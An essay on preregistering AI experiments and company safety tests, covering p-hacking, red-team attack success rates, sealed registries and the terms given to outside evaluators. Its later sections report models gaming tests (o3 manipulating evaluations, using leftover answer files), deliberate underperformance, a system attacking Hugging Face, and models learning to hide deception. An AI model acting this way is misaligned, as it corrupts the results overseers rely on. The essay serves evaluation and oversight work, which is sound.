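Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used GPT-3 in place of people in economics experiments. The paper's experiments cost about $50 in total. Horton argued that registries work for ordinary experiments because each one has a substantial fixed cost. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, he wrote of registering it, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." He proposed "push button" reproducibility instead, in which anyone can copy the code, insert their own access key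 and rerun the study, changing the wording if they like.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions of an experiment and show readers only the one that worked. A plan restores some of the restraint that higher costs used to impose. Vaccaro compares this with PROSPERO, a public registry for reviews of existing research. Registering reviews is now widely accepted because reviewers can reanalyse published studies as often as they like for almost nothing.

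Vaccaro is right that cheap experiments increase the need for a constraint, but Horton argues that they also make preregistration a weaker one. A plan slows down researchers who take it seriously, but others can search first and fill in the form afterward, which adds only the time the form takes. The comparison with PROSPERO shows that people find such registries worthwhile, but not that registration stops anyone from looking at the data first.

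In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning dropped the remark about a dollar from the conclusion and added a section on how easy it is to "prompt hack" such experiments. They recommend publishing all the code and showing that a result holds under many changes to the prompt. For a question about whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, they translated the prompt into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variants with other goods and events, plus ten more meant to produce different answers.

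### What Vaccaro's template requires

Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, but most of it suits red-teaming as well. Before collecting data, researchers record:

- the exact model version (gpt-4-0125-preview, for example, rather than "GPT-4") and the date of access
- for an open model, the precision of its weights and a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does
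- the temperature and other settings, including limits on length, time and retries
- every prompt word for word, including system messages and examples
- the judge's model version and instructions, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse to grade
- whether to exclude, retry or count responses that are malformed, refused or filtered
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
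- the history of pilot runs: how many prompts the team tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped its hypotheses
- a statement that data collection has not begun

The pilot history addresses the problem of cheap experiments most directly. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tests fifteen prompts before registering one, which is often a legitimate part of designing a study. A reader who knows about all fifteen can allow for the luck involved in picking the best.

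The line between piloting and data collection isn't always clear. When data already exist, Baldwin and colleagues suggest exploring a random part, perhaps 35%, and registering a plan before analysing the rest. A red team could likewise explore HarmBench's development behaviours and register a plan before using the test behaviours.

*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) gives a detailed pilot history, listing the trial calls made to models before each registered test and what happened to their outputs. The team excluded or did not analyse most of these outputs, but kept those from two checks that had used the final procedure. Because the paper discloses this, readers can judge whether it matters.

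### Liars, forgetful researchers and changing models

The template can't expose a researcher who runs 100 settings, registers the best and signs a false statement that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially if researchers must also share their raw outputs. That is true if someone can check the statement. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that badges for registration will encourage researchers to register late, and that the fraud will be easy to hide.

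Baldwin and colleagues propose that, as a check, whoever holds an existing data set keep an "electronic checkout" record of who had used which variables and when. Researchers would link to this record in their plans. An AI company could provide something similar, since its servers can record when an account first sent a prompt. But a researcher could use a second account, or download an open model and leave no record with anyone. In a safety study, the company keeping the record may also be the one whose model is being tested.

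The template works better for researchers who are honest but forgetful. Writing down the exclusion rule prevents them from later misremembering it as a more convenient one. The pilot history is less reliable, because researchers may not count a quick trial in a chat window as a pilot, or may lose track after the first dozen prompts. Software that records every call to the model would solve most of this problem.

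If a company changes its model, a researcher may follow the plan exactly and still not test the system it describes. Vaccaro notes that behaviour can change even when the version name stays the same, and recommends keeping complete records of inputs and outputs. Those records show what the model answered at the time. To find out whether the model changed during the study, a team could send the same control prompts many times at the start and the end and compare how often each kind of answer appears. Comparing single answers would be misleading, since some models' answers vary from one call to the next even when the model hasn't changed.

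Companies also withdraw models, as Golchin and Wetter found. A plan can name a substitute, but the result then applies to the substitute rather than the withdrawn model.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the protection that clinical trials get from registering early:

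1. The researcher develops the whole procedure on current models.
2. She registers it, with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. She waits for the first eligible model.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might specify the model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, and what happens if a company launches a new family. Otherwise the researcher could try several new models and find a reason to reject the ones that gave unwelcome results.

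The protocol assumes that nobody on the team can use the model before its release, which is untrue for the developer's own staff and for outside testers with early access. It also assumes that a prompt or setting tuned to produce a false result on one model will often fail to do so on the next.

Thomas and colleagues tested the second assumption on two tasks in which language models labelled data and the right answer was known. In one, the models sorted 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. All were presumably human-written, so the team counted a configuration as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, the models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs, so the team counted a configuration as hacked if it picked the second day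 at least 53% of the time.

The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some prompts were neutral, while others nudged the model towards the false conclusion. The table shows how the hacks performed on the next model, with background rates calculated from the published results.

| Task | Hacks | Failed on next model | Worked again on next model | Hack rate over all usable combinations |
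|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 12 (27%) | 24% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the preceding model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

Most of the 44 hacks in the food-diary result were probably luck. The last column of the table shows that a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next (27% against 24%). A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the paper's threshold for statistical significance with 100 pairs, and neither did so on the next model.

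This is good evidence that the protocol removes the benefit of a lucky search, but weak evidence that it would stop a strong, deliberate manipulation. In the peer-review task, hacks carried over more often than the background rate, so some had a real effect on more than one model.

A dishonest researcher gained only a modest advantage by picking the configuration most likely to carry over. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher registered the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. When only one company's models were eligible, the protocol blocked at least 50%, though some of those samples were very small.

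A more effective trick would be to register several plans and publish only the one that works, which Yamada calls "overissuing". If each hack has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, at least one of five will carry over 79% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another registry, the Open Science Framework, makes plans public after a delay. Neither safeguard would necessarily catch five plans that looked different.

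The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the effect appeared again in the next model about as often as in a repeat measurement on the same model. The median wait was also short, at about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random date during the study period.

Waiting for a better model, without registering a plan, would not have given the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false result, and a researcher free to search through configurations would have found it.

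### When the next model is the target

In these experiments, the language model was a measuring instrument. The reviews and diaries stayed the same, so the correct answer did too. Red-teaming usually tests the model itself, and the developer may have trained the next version to resist the attack in the plan.

The proposal is easiest to adopt for judge models. A team could collect all the responses to its attack, register the grading instructions, and then have the next eligible model grade the responses. The team couldn't tune the instructions to that judge, though the plan should still require the judge to pass a test on human-labelled responses before grading.

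A claim about an attack is harder to test this way. Suppose a team reports an ASR of 58% on one model, and the registered test on the next model, with new requests, gives 20%. The fall could mean that the team had tuned its attack to the original requests, or that the new model is safer. To tell which, the team can also run the attack on the old model with the new requests. If the result is 50%, eight of the 38 points came from the change of requests and 30 from the change of model. Someone else should hold the new requests until the team has registered, because the team could otherwise try them on the old model first.

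Which figure matters depends on the claim. If the team says the attack works on the old model, the relevant figure is 50%, and the 20% doesn't refute the claim. If it says the attack will keep working on future models, the next model is the right test. A low ASR would count against that claim even if the developer had prepared for the attack, since later developers can do the same. A high ASR on a model trained to resist the attack would be unusually strong evidence for it.

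A safer model can make a useless filter look effective. Suppose a filter lowers the ASR from 40% to 20% on current models. If the next model has an ASR of 4% without the filter and 3% with it, the 3% is almost no evidence of how well the filter works. The plan should therefore include a test without the defence, and might accept only models with an ASR of at least, say, 20% in that test. The result would then apply only to models that are still fairly easy to attack.

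The team should also decide in advance what to report if no model qualifies. Similarly, under the plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers would report "premise not met" as their result if the planned comparison turned out to be impossible.

### Code, logs, hashes and replication

Researchers have other ways to support a claim that they didn't search for their result. Each detects different faults.

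| Evidence | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | Programming errors, and results that depend on one wording if someone tries others | Versions that the team tried and dropped |
| Complete run logs | Dropped runs and undisclosed changes to the data | Runs made outside the logging system |
| Hash of the plan, time-stamped by an outsider | Changes to the plan after that time | Experiments run before that time |
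| Independent replication on new requests | Luck, selective reporting and invented results | Faults shared by both teams, such as a poor judge |

Lin (2026) describes a published code repository as an implicit promise that readers can recreate the results. But being able to recreate a result doesn't make it sound. The researcher who chose the best of 100 settings can publish working code, and everyone who runs it may get the same 62%. Vaccaro adds that open code leaves reviewers with little time to find the problem, when the original team already knows what it tried.

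Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults such as selective reporting. They had a language model check the work of two systems that carry out machine learning research automatically. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished papers, and 74% when given the logs and code as well. In one run, the researchers found from the code that a system had tested its method on only part of the data it was given, which its paper didn't mention.

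Those logs came from software that recorded its own steps. Human researchers can run something in another program and leave it out of the log, so logs are more useful for detecting carelessness than deliberate concealment. An auditor who is right 74% of the time will also miss some faults and raise false alarms.

A hash lets a team commit to a plan without publishing it, which is useful when the plan contains dangerous prompts. The team publishes the hash first and the plan later, and readers check that the two match. But a hash doesn't show when the team wrote the plan. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) therefore calls its plan "hash-frozen, not preregistered".

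Several other recent papers have the same limitation. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 17 registered stages, but the times come from the team's own computer, and the paper offers them "as a record, not as proof". *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* gives the time of its plan to the second, but only a private repository recorded it. The compression study overstates the security of the time stamp in Git, a program for tracking changes to files, by calling it an "immutable mark". The user's computer sets that time, and the user can change it.

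An outside registry can prove that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the team had no results by then. The model's release date can prove that, so registering a plan to test a model that hasn't been released yet is much stronger evidence than a time stamp alone.

Independent replication doesn't depend on knowing what the first team did or when. Yamada proposed that journals send registered experiments to outside laboratories and hide the original researchers' names. That would be expensive in psychology, but for many experiments on AI models it would cost little more than the dollar Horton mentioned. The second team has to write or draw new requests, because a result the first team got by luck could recur on the old ones. On new requests, whichever of the 100 equally good settings had scored highest in the first test would score about 50%, whether the first team had lied, forgotten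 or never written a plan.

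## Should AI companies and outside evaluators register their safety tests?

Registration would be most useful for the tests a company cites when it decides that a model is safe to release or use internally. Outsiders see the results the company reports, but seldom know what other tests it ran or when it set the pass mark. Much of a plan could stay secret until after the test if someone outside the company holds a copy. Open-ended searches for unknown problems need more freedom than a plan allows.

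### A company that tests its own product

AI companies usually test their own models, much as drug makers usually pay for the trials of their own drugs. Both see the results first and lose money if they are bad. But a drug maker needs a regulator's approval to sell its drug and generally has to list the trial in a public registry, while an AI company mostly decides for itself whether its results are good enough.

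A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but developers test an AI model repeatedly as they train it and change it in response to the results. Registering every such test would produce too many entries for readers to get through. A workable rule might require a company to register any test whose result it intends to cite in a decision about release or internal use.

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 20% of a certain kind of hacking task, and its new model's true rate is 25%. On a test of 50 tasks, the model will score below 20% by chance about 16% of the time. If the company runs five such tests, each with 50 new tasks, the chance that at least one score falls below the limit is about 59%. The company could accurately report only a test with a low score, and readers would not know about the other four. If all five tests were in a registry,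 readers would see five entries and one result. They could also see if the company published all five results but raised the limit to 30% after registering the tests.

Someone has to compare the registry entries with the reports, as the COMPare team did for medical trials. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes instead that companies hand their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them and share the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997 and has car makers' support although testing is voluntary. Outside testing would stop a company from hiding a bad result, but the company would still choose which tests to hand over.

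### Safety frameworks as prior commitments

The large AI companies already have safety frameworks that state in advance which results call for which safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" level of capability in areas such as biology and hacking. These frameworks resemble registered decision rules, but they can define a threshold in words without specifying how to measure it.

A dispute over how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows how much depends on the measurement. In August 2026 the company said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to the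 private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

With an estimate of 1.97 and a limit of 2, the verdict could depend on the choice of indicator, the comparison period, or the treatment of uncertainty, even with the threshold fixed. A registered plan would have specified all three before anyone had the figures. For instance, it might have required the company to act unless it was at least 90% confident that the factor was below two.

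Companies also change the commitments themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally when its safeguards were not good enough. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Critics call this a broken promise from a company that warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it. A promise to pause constrains a company little until it has a model it would have to hold back, so dropping the promise as models grow more capable removes it when it starts to matter.

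Anthropic announced this change and gave its reasons, unlike the switched outcomes that COMPare found in medical trials. But test results can still influence a change that is made openly. The team in the virus-laboratory trial changed its success threshold without knowing which participants had used AI, whereas a company that rewrites its framework knows how its own models are performing. Anthropic's reason, that competitors would not wait, may be sound whatever its tests showed, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the tests influenced the timing.

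A company could remove much of the doubt with a rule that changes to its framework apply only to models it has not yet tested. If it finds a fault in the old threshold, it can report an already tested model's result under both the old and new thresholds.

When METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise part of its February 2026 risk report, it amended its own review openly, publishing both the original and an updated version, each with an appendix listing the differences. Anthropic has also changed a conclusion in a way that made it look worse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after incidents in cybersecurity tests, while saying that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Readers can see what changed and why, even if they disagree with the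 new rating.

### What outside evaluators may publish

A registry would be easier to enforce if outsiders had access inside the companies, as a few have had since October 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets METR see the evidence and publish conclusions. Six METR employees have desks at the company and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

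METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right that let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

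When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report. White wrote that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI used to have more control over what outside evaluators published. Contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before any publication, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A year later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask these organisations to redact confidential information and delay publication.

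The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, set out its terms in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What the company may keep out of the report | What the evaluator may still disclose |
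|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Sensitive information in agreed categories | Its conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and every result on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

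The ban on Transluce publishing its results on internal models matters most for registration. If OpenAI never released a model, the public would not learn from Transluce how it had behaved, even if a registered plan had promised to report it. The full report does go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers would see it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the evaluators have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Narrow access would also make a registry hard to police, because an evaluator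 who sees only the agreed material is unlikely to find an unregistered test.

### Reading what the plan did not foresee

The two largest OpenAI pilots differ in how much is planned beforehand. Apollo Research will assess four claims stated in advance, such as that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo could register these claims almost unchanged, although it would also have to specify what evidence would count against each one. METR will choose its own priorities within a large training run and revise its searches as it goes, which is closer to the free search that an attacker needs.

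In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, doubts that there is much to register yet. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so investigators should form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This is a good argument against demanding a fixed plan for every investigation, but a weaker one against registering pass marks, because having to write down a pass mark would expose a claim that is too vague to test.

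Models sometimes cheat in ways that even a well-defined test plan doesn't cover. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR found OpenAI's o3 inclined to manipulate tests in its own favour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on cheating in evaluations. Suppose a model completes 12 of 50 hacking tasks, but found the answers to five of them in a file the testers had left behind. Its registered score is 24%, which is above the 20% limit in the earlier example. Counting those five as failures lowers the score to 14%. A program that scored the test exactly as planned would not detect the problem.

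A model may also fail on purpose to appear less capable. OpenAI says that reading models' step-by-step reasoning let outside evaluators identify such cases, which they might otherwise have missed. Gringras likewise found his 48-point scoring error by reading the responses.

A plan should therefore guarantee that people can inspect the transcripts for problems, including ones nobody has thought of. It could require them to read a random sample of, say, 100, and let them read as many others as they like. If they find cheating, they should report the score with and without the affected runs. The people who decide which runs to exclude should not know whether their decisions will bring the model under the limit, because they could otherwise use "cheating" as an excuse to discard unwelcome results.

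Inspection also has to start before a model is finished. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A registry that covered only the last tests before release would also miss such failures.

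### Speed, secrecy and models that read the plan

Companies release models quickly, and outside testers already complain that they have too little time. METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model, and expected that more effort would have elicited better performance. Writing a plan takes some of that time, but testers can write most of the plan while the model is still in training and reuse it for the next model. A plan can also set a minimum number of working days for testing, which would protect against a hurried test that makes a dangerous model look weak.

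Secrecy is a harder problem. Competitors might learn from a public plan that a company has a new model and what it can do. For a test of biological weapons skills, the plan might also list the steps that a malicious reader would need. Companies could publish the threshold and counting rule without the tasks, but even the choice of topics can reveal sensitive information.

Another worry is that models will learn from published plans. Developers may train on these plans by accident, as they may on public test prompts, and a model that knows how testers look for deception could become better at hiding it. Cotra notes that it's already hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Keeping the prompts secret helps less than it does with an ordinary benchmark, because a model may be able to recognise a scenario from its description alone.

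Disclosure can also discourage companies from testing for risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR has acknowledged this problem and suggested disclosing some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Sealing a registered plan would not remove the incentive to avoid testing, because a company that never runs a test has nothing to register, so only a list of compulsory tests would remove it.

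### Sealed registration

Under sealed registration, an outside body holds the plan and publishes it later. For a company's safety test, it could work as follows:

1. Before the first run, the company deposits the full plan with the outside body. The public entry gives the date, the general area of risk, a code name for the model and a hash of the plan.
2. The company may amend the plan, but the body keeps every version and records whether any results existed at the time.
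3. By a fixed date, the company reports the result or explains why there is none. If it does neither, the body says so publicly.
4. After an agreed period, perhaps six months, the body publishes the plan. It removes dangerous details itself and describes what it has removed.

Unlike publishing a hash alone, this approach creates a public entry for each plan, so a company that deposited ten plans and opened only the one that worked would leave nine unexplained entries. The entries would reveal little to competitors or models before the plans were opened.

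A company could still run a test before filing a sealed entry for it. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's records could check for this, and Transluce will see many transcripts from earlier evaluation runs at OpenAI. Evaluators could sample past runs and look for any that resemble a registered test but began before it was registered. This would make it riskier to hide earlier runs, although a determined company might still keep them out of the records.

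The body that holds the plans would need good security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. An outside organisation can evidently handle such material. But METR (2026) also reported two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March attackers stole a key to public models and ran up charges, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A single body with sealed plans from every major company would be a more attractive target than METR.

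An organisation that doesn't also want to test the models would be a safer choice to run the registry. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access might hesitate to announce that the company had missed a deadline. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

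The date for opening the sealed plan has to be binding from the start. Anthropic's reply to the House of Commons committee shows the risk of letting a company decide later whether to disclose. The company's reasons for secrecy may still apply then, and outsiders can't overrule it. If a contract gives the registry the right to publish, the company can argue about particular passages but can't keep the whole plan sealed.

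### Is any of this compulsory?

No law appears to require an AI company to register its plan for each safety test before running it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closest in one respect, because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. This covers a company that openly changes its thresholds, but not one that leaves tests unreported or chooses a measurement that suits it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to write a framework in advance.

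Other commitments deal more with using outside evaluators than with those evaluators' test plans. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A requirement to give those evaluators a list of planned tests before the results arrive would fit well in that proposal.
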